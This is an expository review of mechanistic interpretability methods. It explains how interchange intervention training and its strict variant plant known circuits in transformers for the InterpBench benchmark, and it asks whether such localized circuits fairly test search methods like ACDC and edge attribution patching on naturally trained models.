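# Planted circuits and distributed computation: does supervising chosen components misrepresent natural models?

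## Circuits, interventions and the ways a network can store a variable

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network runs. Nobody writes that algorithm; training adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the network gives good answers. Researchers must infer the algorithm from the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output. A typical finding is a *circuit*, a small part of the network that researchers claim carries out one particular task.

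Such claims are hard to check. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) describe the difficulty as circular, because testing whether a protocol can tell true circuits from false ones requires models whose true circuits are already known. Nobody knows the true circuits of the models that interest researchers. Some researchers have instead relied on qualitative evidence or on circuits worked out by hand, which take a lot of labour and may themselves be wrong.

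Other researchers build networks whose circuits are known in advance. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a network, and a method called strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) trains a network to store each variable of a known algorithm in a part that the researcher chose beforehand. A *planted circuit* is one that someone has put into a network by supervising chosen places inside it. A *natural model* is a network trained only on its task or on text, with no supervision of its internals. If a method for finding circuits misses a planted circuit, it has failed a test with a known answer. The value of passing that test depends on whether natural models store their variables in a similar way.

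### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At every token position it keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which each layer updates by adding to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two kinds of component that make these updates. An *attention head* takes in the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, weights them, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the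 stream. The numbers just after the nonlinear function are the MLP's *neurons*. The model multiplies the final stream by one more matrix to get a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary.

Since every part contributes by addition, the final stream is a plain sum:

final stream = token embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Two heads can therefore each supply half of some quantity, and a later layer receives only the sum of their contributions.

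A *component* is a built-in part such as one head or one MLP layer. A *site* is any place where a researcher can read or replace activations, such as a component's output, a set of neurons, or the residual stream at one layer. In a graph of the model with components as nodes and their connections as edges, a *circuit* is the subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

The best-known circuit performs *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this, and identifies a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Three classes perform the main steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) steer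 later attention away from "John", and name mover heads copy the remaining name. The task is still used as a test bed, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which chose it because single-token answers are easy to score and GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and others wrong.

### Swapping activations

To claim that a network runs an algorithm, one first has to write the algorithm as a graph of variables, called a *high-level causal model*. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses a puzzle with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, Y₁ and Y₂, which record whether the first and second pairs match, and its output records whether Y₁ equals Y₂. An *alignment* then maps each variable to the site in the network that is meant to carry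 it. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues wired by hand, four neurons of the first hidden layer carry Y₁ and the other four carry Y₂.

An *interchange intervention* tests such a claim. One runs the network on a source input and saves its activations, then runs it on a base input, overwrites the activations at one site with the saved ones, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. One then makes the matching change in the high-level model and compares the two outputs. Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "false". Suppose the source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "false". Replacing the base's Y₁ with the source's makes both pairs count as non-matching, so the algorithm outputs "true". If the four neurons carry Y₁, the network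 must also output "true", an answer that neither input produces by itself. Three shapes in four places make 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source, so one can run every swap. The *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree.

Researchers who work on language models usually call the same operation *activation patching*. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), the source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the prompt that receives the patch is "The Colosseum is in". If overwriting one layer's activation at one position moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to carry the difference between the prompts. The experiment doesn't test anything the two prompts have in common, so the choice of source prompt determines which variable it can detect. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates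 where the model handles the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where it handles the language (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

*Ablation* removes information by similar means. Resampling ablation replaces an activation with its value on another input, mean ablation with its average over a set of inputs, and zero ablation with zero. The choice affects the result. Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may rely on the average activation as a constant. They also found its results noisy. They instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name belongs in a given place and removes the information that one of the names has occurred before. Heimersheim and Nanda also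 prefer activations from real prompts, since these tend to keep the network closer to its normal states.

The usual score for a circuit, *faithfulness*, measures how well the circuit reproduces the full model's output when the researcher ablates everything outside it. In the full model, the average logit difference, the margin by which the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John", is 3.56. The IOI circuit keeps 87% of that margin, falling short by 0.46. Wang and colleagues also scored a cruder circuit that leaves out whole classes of heads. It missed the full model's margin by only 0.1, but further knockouts showed that it was less complete than the IOI circuit. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't identify the right circuit, and in a natural model there is no known correct circuit to compare against.

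### One variable, stored four ways

A variable is *localized* if one or a few sites carry it, so that replacing the activations there changes the variable and nothing else. Otherwise it is *distributed*, which can happen in three ways, and replacing activations has different effects in each.

Let V be a variable that the algorithm needs, and let N be a nuisance quantity that the network also tracks. The base input has V = 3, the source input has V = 7, and both have N = 1. In the localized case, one neuron holds V and another holds N, so replacing the first neuron's activation on the base input with its activation on the source input changes V to 7 and leaves N at 1.

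Now suppose that the network *mixes* the two across the neurons of one site:

h₁ = (V + N)/√2  h₂ = (V − N)/√2

Nothing is lost, because later layers can recover V as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and N as (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The swaps, however, come out differently:

| | √2·h₁ | √2·h₂ | V | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Source input | 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Base, with h₁ swapped in from the source | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
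| Base, with the direction (h₁ + h₂)/√2 swapped in | 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

Swapping h₁ alone produces V = 5, a value that neither input has, and changes N even though both inputs have the same N. Swapping along the direction (h₁ + h₂)/√2 moves the pair of activations along that direction until V reaches the source's value. It leaves the perpendicular component unchanged, so only V changes. Swapping both neurons would give the same result here, but only because N is equal in the two inputs. If N were 2 in the source, swapping both neurons would change N to 2, while swapping along the direction would leave it at 1.

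*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case. A tiny linear network computes the logical AND of two inputs without error, but its weights rotate the inputs by 20° before storing them in two hidden units. If the first unit's value from the input (true, true) is copied into a run on (false, true), the output should become true under the AND algorithm, but it stays false. After the coordinates are rotated back by 20°, every swap gives the output expected under the algorithm. The first test would therefore have wrongly suggested, because of the coordinates chosen, that the network does not implement AND with two separate variables. The paper's proposed method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the rotation by gradient descent.

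A network can also split a variable across several components. If two heads each write V/2 into the residual stream, swapping one head's output from a run where V = 7 into a run where V = 3 gives 7/2 + 3/2 = 5, halfway to the target. Only swapping both gives 7. Each head's individual effect shrinks as more heads share the variable. With ten heads each writing V/10, swapping one moves V only from 3 to 3.4. A search that drops every component with a small individual effect could miss all ten. No rotation inside one head fixes this, because no head holds all of V.

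The last possibility is *redundant copies*. Two heads each write the full value of V to separate places, and the component that reads them uses the smaller copy. If V is 3 in the base and 7 in the source, swapping in one copy from the source leaves a 7 and a 3, so the answer stays at 3. If V is 7 in the base and 3 in the source, the same swap changes the answer to 3. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with logic gates. When either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour (an OR gate), corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one in a corrupted run restores the behaviour. When the behaviour needs both (an AND gate), the pattern reverses. Which components a search finds therefore depends in part on the direction of patching.

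GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. They suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favours networks that can work without them. Compensation is usually only partial, though. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up about 70% of the lost effect, leaving enough of the effect for a single ablation to detect.

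### Why variables mix: bases and superposition

Where an architecture treats all coordinates alike, variables can be mixed across neurons without any special cause. In a linear network f(x) = xW₁W₂, any rotation O satisfies xW₁W₂ = (xW₁O)(O⁻¹W₂), so rotating the hidden activations and undoing the rotation in the next matrix leaves the outputs unchanged. The architecture therefore doesn't single out any individual coordinate of the hidden layer, and the same is true of the residual stream. In an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so a rotation before it no longer cancels with its inverse after it. The neurons then form a *privileged basis*, meaning coordinates that the architecture singles out. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stresses that a privileged basis encourages variables to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they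 will.

One reason they often fail to line up is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were frequently active, the networks represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks represented all five, as directions arranged in a pentagon. These directions overlap, so each active feature looks like a slight activation of others. The network can tolerate this interference because sparse features are rarely active together.

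Superposition makes neurons *polysemantic*, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated features, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features at right angles to each other and at 45° to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, and a rotation separates the features without loss. V and N above have the same geometry. No rotation can separate five features in two dimensions, and a swap along one feature's direction disturbs its neighbours. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes hypothetical neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels, with neither feature represented anywhere else. Each feature is then stored in a single neuron, but swapping that neuron changes both features.

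Training that plants a circuit favours the localized arrangement. It rewards the network when a swap at the chosen site changes V as the algorithm prescribes, and the strict version also penalizes it when swaps elsewhere change the output. Does such training impose a localization that ordinarily trained models lack? And are methods validated on these networks biased towards reporting localized structure, including in natural models that mix, split or duplicate their variables?

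## How training with swapped activations plants a known circuit

### Compiling a program into weights

One way to get a network with a known algorithm is to write its weights directly instead of training them. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. An elementwise operation transforms each item of a sequence separately, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation chooses which positions each position looks at and averages some quantity over them, as an attention head does. For example, the program frac_prevs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It sets is_x to 1 wherever the token is "x" and to 0 elsewhere, then averages is_x over all positions up to the current one. For the input "xacx" the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

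Tracr represents the program as a graph and lists the values each variable can take, which are finite because the vocabulary and input length are. It replaces every elementwise operation with an MLP block from a hand-made library and every select-aggregate operation with an attention block. It then assigns the blocks to layers in an order that respects their dependencies and writes out the weight matrices. Tracr reserves a subspace of the residual stream for each variable, orthogonal to all the others. The compiled frac_prevs model has a 14-dimensional stream, with twelve dimensions for the input, one for is_x and one for the answer. A single MLP layer writes is_x, and a single attention head writes the answer.

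Compiled models are an extreme case of localized computation, which makes them unusual test cases. Gupta and colleagues object that most of their weights and activations are zero, that no features are in superposition, and that the task occupies only a small part of the activations. A search method could do well on such a network for reasons that do not carry over to a trained one. Lindner and colleagues themselves advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

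They also tried to make the models more realistic by compressing them. They froze the compiled weights and trained one matrix that maps the residual stream to fewer dimensions, with a loss that rewards both correct outputs and layer activations close to the original ones. The frac_prevs model went from 14 dimensions to 6 with no loss in performance. The matrix kept is_x and the answer mostly in dimensions of their own, dropped the tokens that the task ignores, and stored the position variables in overlapping directions. A compressed sorting model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the compiled model, where 1 would mean the same direction. The compiled program stores each token's target position as a separate on/off entry for each possible position. The compressed model seems to have replaced these entries with a single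 number, so the compiler's labels no longer described it exactly.

Gradient descent had stored a variable differently from the original, even though the loss included a term for staying close to it. To get weights from training and still know which circuit they implement, one needs a loss that tests what each part of the network does.

### Interchange intervention training

Such a loss already existed, though its inventors had a different use for it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, wanted networks to generalize better by building in what people already know about a task's structure. Their method, interchange intervention training (IIT), takes the swap that researchers use to test a finished network and makes it a training objective. Let H be the high-level model, N the network, V a variable of H, and Π(V) the site in N that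 the alignment assigns to V. Write IntInv(M, b, s, V) for the output of a model M on the base input b when V takes the value it has on the source input s. The loss is

L_IIT = Σ₍b,s₎ Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

where Loss is an ordinary measure of error such as cross-entropy. The high-level model supplies the correct answer for a computation that may correspond to no real input, and the network learns to give that answer. Since the swapped activations come from a second run of the same network, gradients flow back through both runs, and the weights below the swap receive two corrections at once.

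A network with two hidden units that computes the logical AND of two inputs, coded as 1 for true and 0 for false, makes the effect visible:

unit 1 = 0.45·x₁ + 0.05·x₂  unit 2 = 0.05·x₁ + 0.5·x₂

The network answers "true" when its two units sum to more than 1, which happens only for the input (1, 1), so all its answers are right. The high-level model has one variable for each input, and each variable is aligned with one unit. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping the first unit makes both variables true, so the high-level model answers "true". The network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95 and answers "false". Of the 32 possible swaps, 6 fail like this, for an IIA of 81.25%. A single IIT update on one such swap raises 0.45 to 0.5012 and 0.5 to 0.5512, lowers the threshold to 0.9488 and slightly raises the output weights. After that, all 32 swaps give the right answer. The two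 small weights of 0.05 do not change, however, so each unit still depends slightly on the other input, even though an IIA of 100% means that this dependence never changes a final answer.

Geiger and colleagues proved that if the IIT loss is exactly zero, the high-level model is a valid abstraction of the network, meaning that every aligned swap has the same result in both. The converse is false, because the AND network reaches 100% IIA with a loss above zero.

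In IIT, the researcher has to supply the alignment. Geiger and colleagues chose theirs based on the architecture, convenience, and trial and error. Their vision task shows four handwritten digits in a grid. The top left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. Digits 0 to 3 select the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left and 7 to 9 the bottom right. In ResNet18, a convolutional image network, they divided the layer after the first pooling step into quadrants and aligned each quadrant with the digit directly below it. Other partitions and layers close to the output didn't work.

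In a navigation task, a network with a recurrent language encoder turned a command and a grid world into a series of moves. The researchers arbitrarily split a vector of 75 numbers into three blocks of 25 for the target's size, colour and shape, and a vector of 100 into halves for the vertical and horizontal distance. The blocks of 25 are interchangeable before training, so the researchers alone decided where the finished network would represent colour. In the third task, the language model BERT judged how two sentences relate logically. The researchers placed the variable in the activations above the first sentence's verb and tried six different layers. Accuracy and IIA were both close to 100% from layer 6 upward, while the first few layers did worse.

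The vision experiments compare IIT with other ways of using the same knowledge. The test set contains digits in positions where they never appeared in training.

| Training method | Test accuracy | IIA on training data | IIA on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Extra classifiers that read each digit from its quadrant | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Extra training images with swapped quadrants | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
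| IIT | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| IIT and extra classifiers | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |

The IIT results also depended on swaps between quadrants, in which the activations for one digit replace those for a digit in another position. Without these swaps, test accuracy fell to 0.09%. Ordinary training already reached an IIA of 88.80% on the training data. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to convolutions, which keep information near the part of the image it came from. Here IIT reinforced a localization that the architecture already favoured, although under ordinary training that localization broke down on unfamiliar inputs.

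Gains on the navigation task were smaller. On commands with unfamiliar combinations involving size, exact matches rose from 41.67% to 65.65% with IIT, and to 74.84% with IIT and the extra classifiers. On unfamiliar directions, exact matches reached 0.26% with IIT alone and 14.72% with both. In the sentence task, training on extra examples gave perfect answers but a very low IIA, so a network can solve the task without storing the variable where the researchers expected it.

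### What swaps at aligned sites cannot detect

IIT only ever swaps sites that the alignment names. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the resulting gap with the function 3x + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which is aligned. Suppose that the aligned node computes 3x + 2, that a second node adds x, and that a third adds −x. The two extra terms cancel, so the network is always right. With a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 4, the swaps give:

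| Node swapped | Aligned node | Second node | Third node | Output | Output under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Aligned node | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| Second node | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |
| Third node | 5 | 1 | −4 | 2 | 5 |
| Second and third together | 5 | 4 | −4 | 5 | 5 |

IIT tests only the first two rows, and both are perfect, so the loss is zero. The guarantee that Geiger and colleagues proved also holds, because it concerns only the aligned node. But two nodes outside the supposed circuit depend on x and affect the output. A search method that reported them would describe the network correctly, but they would be counted as errors when compared with the answer key.

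The remedy is a second loss that swaps unaligned nodes and demands that nothing happen. With U for an unaligned node and y_b for the correct output on the base input, the *strictness loss* is

L_strict = Σ₍b,s₎ Loss( y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U) )

Swapping the second node gives a squared error of (8 − 5)² = 9. More generally, if the two extra nodes add cx and −cx, swapping either one changes the output by c times the difference between source and base, and the loss grows with c². Training therefore pushes c towards zero.

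The loss does not force the unaligned nodes to output zero. For example, the aligned node could compute 3x − 8 while an unaligned node adds 10 for every input. The total is still 3x + 2, and swapping in the unaligned node's activation from another input changes nothing, because that activation is also 10. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that unaligned nodes may keep contributing a constant, and that this contribution is constant only for inputs in the training task. Setting the unaligned node to zero would make the answer wrong, which is one reason zero ablation shows more influence outside the planted circuits than swapping does.

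### The strict algorithm

SIIT, the strict version of IIT, combines the two losses with ordinary training. For each batch of base and source inputs, the algorithm makes three separate updates to the weights:

1. It picks a variable of the high-level model at random, swaps it there, swaps the aligned site in the network, and trains the network towards the high-level model's output.
2. It picks an unaligned node at random, swaps it, and trains the network towards the correct answer for the base input.
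3. It runs the network on the base input without any swap and trains it towards the correct answer.

The IIT loss and the plain behaviour loss each had a weight of 1, while the strictness weight varied by task between 0.4 and 10. For their main models, Gupta and colleagues trained on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs per task, which usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card. They stopped when IIA and strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA) both reached 100% on a separate validation set. SIIA is the share of swaps at unaligned nodes that leave the output unchanged.

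The two pressures conflict. In a sweep over four tasks with ten passes through the data, a strictness weight of 0.5 gave the best average results. Lower values reduced SIIA and higher values reduced IIA. Results also depended on the task and the random seed. In a second sweep, over seven tasks and ten seeds, the standard deviation averaged about 9 percentage points for IIA and 8 for SIIA, though results on some tasks barely varied.

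These losses treat the three forms of distribution differently. SIIT trains against splitting a variable across components. If an aligned head and a spare head each write half of a variable V, swapping either one moves V only halfway to its value on the source input. The IIT loss penalizes this for the aligned head, because swapping that head should move V all the way, and the strictness loss penalizes it for the spare head, because swapping that head should not move V at all.

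In SIIT as Gupta and colleagues used it, both losses replace the whole output of a head or an MLP layer, so training localizes V to a component but doesn't constrain how the component's output encodes V across its dimensions. They note that the losses also leave open whether a head works through which positions it attends to or through what it copies from them. They suggest planting variables in subspaces as future work.

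### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used this method to produce InterpBench, a collection of 86 transformers. For 85 of them, the high-level model is a Tracr model compiled from a short program. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from an existing collection called TracrBench. The tasks are small, such as removing repeated tokens, classifying tokens by how often they occur, and counting the prime factors of each number.

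The trained network has the same number of layers as the compiled one but more attention heads, with up to four per layer where compiled models usually have one or two. The extra heads lie outside the circuit, so they test whether a search method rejects components that don't belong. Gupta and colleagues mapped each layer to the same layer, each MLP to the MLP in that layer, and each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. A planted head's position within its layer is therefore random and doesn't show where ordinary training would put the computation.

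The last model performs a simplified version of the IOI task that keeps only the three main steps of the circuit in GPT-2 small. It has 6 layers with 4 heads each. Each step is aligned with an entire layer, so this model provides less evidence about single heads than the others do. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also trained an IOI model with a known circuit for *MIB*, a benchmark that otherwise uses naturally trained language models, so that they could score methods against a definite answer.

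To test whether the strictness loss was needed, Gupta and colleagues trained a second set of models on the same 16 main tasks with the strictness weight set to zero. They swapped every node in both sets and measured its *node effect*, the share of swaps after which the output differs from the correct answer for the base input. For tasks with a numerical answer, outputs 0.05 away from the correct answer counted as different.

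In the IIT models, the aligned nodes behaved as the algorithm requires, but many nodes outside the circuit also had a substantial effect. In the SIIT models, the largest effect of any node outside the circuit was 0.09, in the model for frac_prevs. It was 0.04 in a model that extracts unique tokens and at most 0.01 in all the others. Nodes inside the circuit usually had an effect of 1.00, and in 11 of the 16 models all of them did. Replacing activations with their averages, an intervention not used in training, produced the same clear gap between the two groups.

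The experiment shows that IIT alone does not confine a computation to its assigned place. It is weaker evidence for SIIT, because the strictness loss minimizes almost exactly the node effects that the experiment measures, and the models were trained until they passed a similar test. Some planted nodes also do less than their labels suggest. In the model trained to return its input unchanged, at least one node inside the circuit has an effect of 0.00. The answer key lists this node because the compiled program contains it, but swapping its activations never changes an answer. A method that left the node out would be marked wrong, even though that choice is defensible.

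### One update, and several swaps at once

Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, revised the algorithm while training models in which several circuits share one MLP. They were concerned about making three updates per batch, because this moves the network through three different loss landscapes in turn instead of toward a minimum of one. But summing the three losses and updating once gave worse results, as Gupta and colleagues had also found.

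Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected the optimizer. Adam, the usual variant of gradient descent, scales each step using a running average of past gradients and another of their squares. A setting called β₂ controls how far back the average of squares reaches. At the default of 0.999, it spans roughly the last thousand steps. Lowering β₂ to 0.9, or about ten steps, let the models converge with a single update on the summed loss. They also lowered the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0002 over training and cut the weight of the behaviour loss to 0.4. They reasoned that the behaviour loss and the strictness loss both reward the right answer, but the first encourages the network to use all its parts while the second encourages it to do without the spare ones.

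Their other change is meant to prevent backups like the ones in GPT-2 small. The original algorithm swaps one unaligned node at a time. Suppose a network has three attention heads and one MLP, and the circuit consists of head A and the MLP. If the spare heads B and C compute the same variable as A, the MLP could compare the three values and discard whichever disagrees with the others. Swapping B or C alone would then never change the output, so the strictness loss would stay at zero even though both heads take part in the computation. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore swap each unaligned node with a probability of 50%, so that some swaps replace B and C together.

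They offered the trick as speculation, and the IIT loss rules out its plain form because it swaps A as well. The table takes a case where the variable is 3 in the base and 7 in the source, and compares the output that training requires with two rules the MLP might follow. Under the majority rule, the MLP uses the value that most heads supply. Under the weighted rule, A adds 3 to the logit of its value, while B and C each add 1 to the logits of theirs.

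| Heads swapped | A | B | C | Required | Majority rule | Weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A (IIT loss) | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| B (strictness loss) | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B and C (random subsets only) | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The majority rule fails when A is swapped, because B and C still hold the old value and outnumber A. The IIT loss covered this case from the start, so any rule that passes must follow A even when B and C agree on a different value. If the MLP receives only the three values, it must also follow A when B and C are swapped instead, because A again holds one value while B and C hold the other.

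To get around this, the MLP would need another source for the variable that no swap changes, such as the embedding of the current token. It could then use the value from B and C when A matches the embedding and B and C agree, and use A's value otherwise. This rule passes the first three rows and fails the fourth, so random subsets rule it out but the original algorithm does not. It is also contrived, because a network that can read the variable from the embedding has little need for the heads.

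The weighted rule is more likely to survive training. Head A wins every row, by 3 to 2 at worst, so the model scores 100% on both accuracies with or without random subsets. Cross-entropy would still be lower with all the weight on A, because the correct answer would then always lead by 5, whereas under the weighted rule its lead shrinks to 1 when A is swapped. But training stops once the accuracies reach 100%, which may happen before the copies in B and C have faded. Those copies never decide the answer as long as A supplies some real value. If an ablation wiped out A's contribution, B and C could restore the correct answer, much as the backup name movers do, but none of the three losses includes such an ablation. SIIT can therefore rule out spare copies that compete with the planted one, but it has no direct means of ruling out copies that decide the answer only when the planted one is ablated.

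Swapping one node at a time can also be stricter than swapping random subsets. In the 3x + 2 network, the two unaligned nodes cancel each other, so swapping both leaves the output at 5. Swapping one at a time exposes this pair on every draw, whereas random subsets expose it on half of them.

### How often the training succeeds

Gupta and colleagues adopted the summed loss, the lower β₂ and the random subsets for the 69 models they added to InterpBench after their main experiments. They trained these models for up to 3,000 passes through the data, and many ended just below 100% on both accuracies. The model that counts how often each token occurs, for example, reached 99.92% IIA and 99.62% SIIA.

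The same procedure can place one program in very different networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to plant a single compiled model in transformers with 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads and embeddings of 32 to 2,048 dimensions. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) applied InterpBench's procedure to 30 further programs from TracrBench and succeeded with only 8. One program didn't compile within the time limit, and 21 of the trained models failed to reproduce their program's outputs on new inputs. InterpBench had already drawn 59 programs from that collection, so the 30 may have included the harder ones. Either way, the planted models available for testing are only those that could be trained to run a program in the chosen components.

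The InterpBench models are also less varied than their number suggests. Of the 84 that Tan and colleagues considered, 48 had the same circuit as one of 8 others at the level of detail that the benchmark scores, and one more was defective. Many of the later tasks apply a single function to each token, such as squaring or doubling it, and Tracr compiles such a function into one MLP that works as a lookup table. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reported that some tasks in the first release didn't work as intended and others were pure memorization. They considered five tasks the most robust, including frac_prevs. All five require the network to combine information from several positions, so they need attention heads.

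## The case for testing methods on planted, localized circuits

If a method cannot find a circuit that sits in a few chosen heads of a tiny network, nobody should trust it on a large one. This argument for planted models holds even if language models do not store their variables in so few components.

### Hand-found circuits as answer keys

Researchers used to test search methods mostly against circuits that people had worked out by hand, such as the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues examined how well that circuit serves as ground truth. Using 10,000 IOI prompts, they replaced the activations of each head and MLP layer in turn with activations from another prompt and measured the node effect. Nodes inside the circuit had an average effect of 0.028, and nodes outside it 0.009. The two groups overlap, so some nodes outside the circuit matter more than some inside it. Gupta and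 colleagues left the first MLP layer out of this comparison. Its effect is 0.999, so the model almost never answers correctly after the replacement. Wang and colleagues did not study this layer when they worked out the circuit, so a search method scored against their circuit would be penalized for correctly reporting it.

A planted circuit is meant to remove this uncertainty. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues more broadly that the field should validate whole methods as well as single findings, and that a good benchmark should, among other things, allow comparison with known explanations.

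Gupta and colleagues go further and write that InterpBench "serves as a worst-case analysis" for interpretability techniques. The phrase is confusing at first, because they intend the planted models as the easy case. They mean that a method which fails on these models will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models either. Written out, the argument runs:

1. To check whether a method finds the right circuit, one needs a network whose circuit is already known.
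2. Planted networks meet this condition, and natural language models do not.
3. Planted networks are easier to analyse than large language models in every respect that affects the method.
4. Therefore a method that fails on planted networks will also fail on large language models.

Gupta and colleagues don't state the third premise, but there is a good deal of support for it. The models are tiny, each performs one task, and training has silenced the spare components. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, add some evidence about scoring. They ran four search methods, compared pairs of equally large circuits that the same method had found, and counted how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. This happened in 8.7% of pairs on ten planted models and in 18.0% on four tasks in natural models.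 The two sets differ in tasks and size as well as in training, so planting alone can't be assumed to explain the gap, but the gap is in the direction that the premise predicts.

### Five search methods on 16 models

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on their 16 main models, which fall into three families.

*Automatic Circuit DisCovery* (ACDC) starts at the model's output and works backwards through the graph, replacing the activation on one edge at a time with its value on another input. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge and continues with the smaller graph.

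*Subnetwork probing* (SP) puts an adjustable mask on every node and uses gradient descent to learn which masks can close without spoiling the output, penalizing every mask that stays open. An edgewise version does the same for connections.

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates the effect of all edges at once, without running a separate swap for each. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

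effect ≈ (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v

where a_u and a′_u are u's outputs on the original and the other input, a_v is the input to v, and m is the score that measures the model's behaviour. EAP with *integrated gradients* (EAP-IG) replaces the slope at the original input by an average of slopes at several points on the way to the other input. It costs more passes through the network and gives a better approximation when the slope changes along the way.

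Every method can be set to keep more or fewer edges, so Gupta and colleagues compared them by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen edge of the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. They compared ACDC with each of the other methods using a p-value and an effect size. The effect size is the probability that ACDC's AUROC on one randomly drawn model exceeds the other method's AUROC on another, so 0.5 means no difference.

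| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Node SP | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edgewise SP | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat node SP on the planted models. The ACDC paper had earlier found the two about equally good on a handful of tasks, mostly with hand-found circuits, so the planted models showed a difference that the earlier tests had not. ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable, and plain EAP came last by a wide margin.

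Gupta and colleagues also conclude that ACDC is substantially better than edgewise SP, but their results hardly support this. By their own scale, an effect size of 0.541 is too low to count even as small. They say they used an unpaired test, but with 16 results per method and that effect size, such a test would give a p-value of about 0.7. The reported 0.028 seems to come from comparing the methods model by model, in which case ACDC was ahead by a small but fairly consistent margin. On the model that checks whether each word's length is odd or even, though, every other method except plain EAP did better than ACDC.

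### How realistic are the planted models?

We learn more from a search method's failure on planted models if those models resemble trained networks in ways that affect the method. Gupta and colleagues tested the resemblance by comparing networks of the same size that they had compiled, trained with IIT, trained with SIIT, or trained in the ordinary way on the same task.

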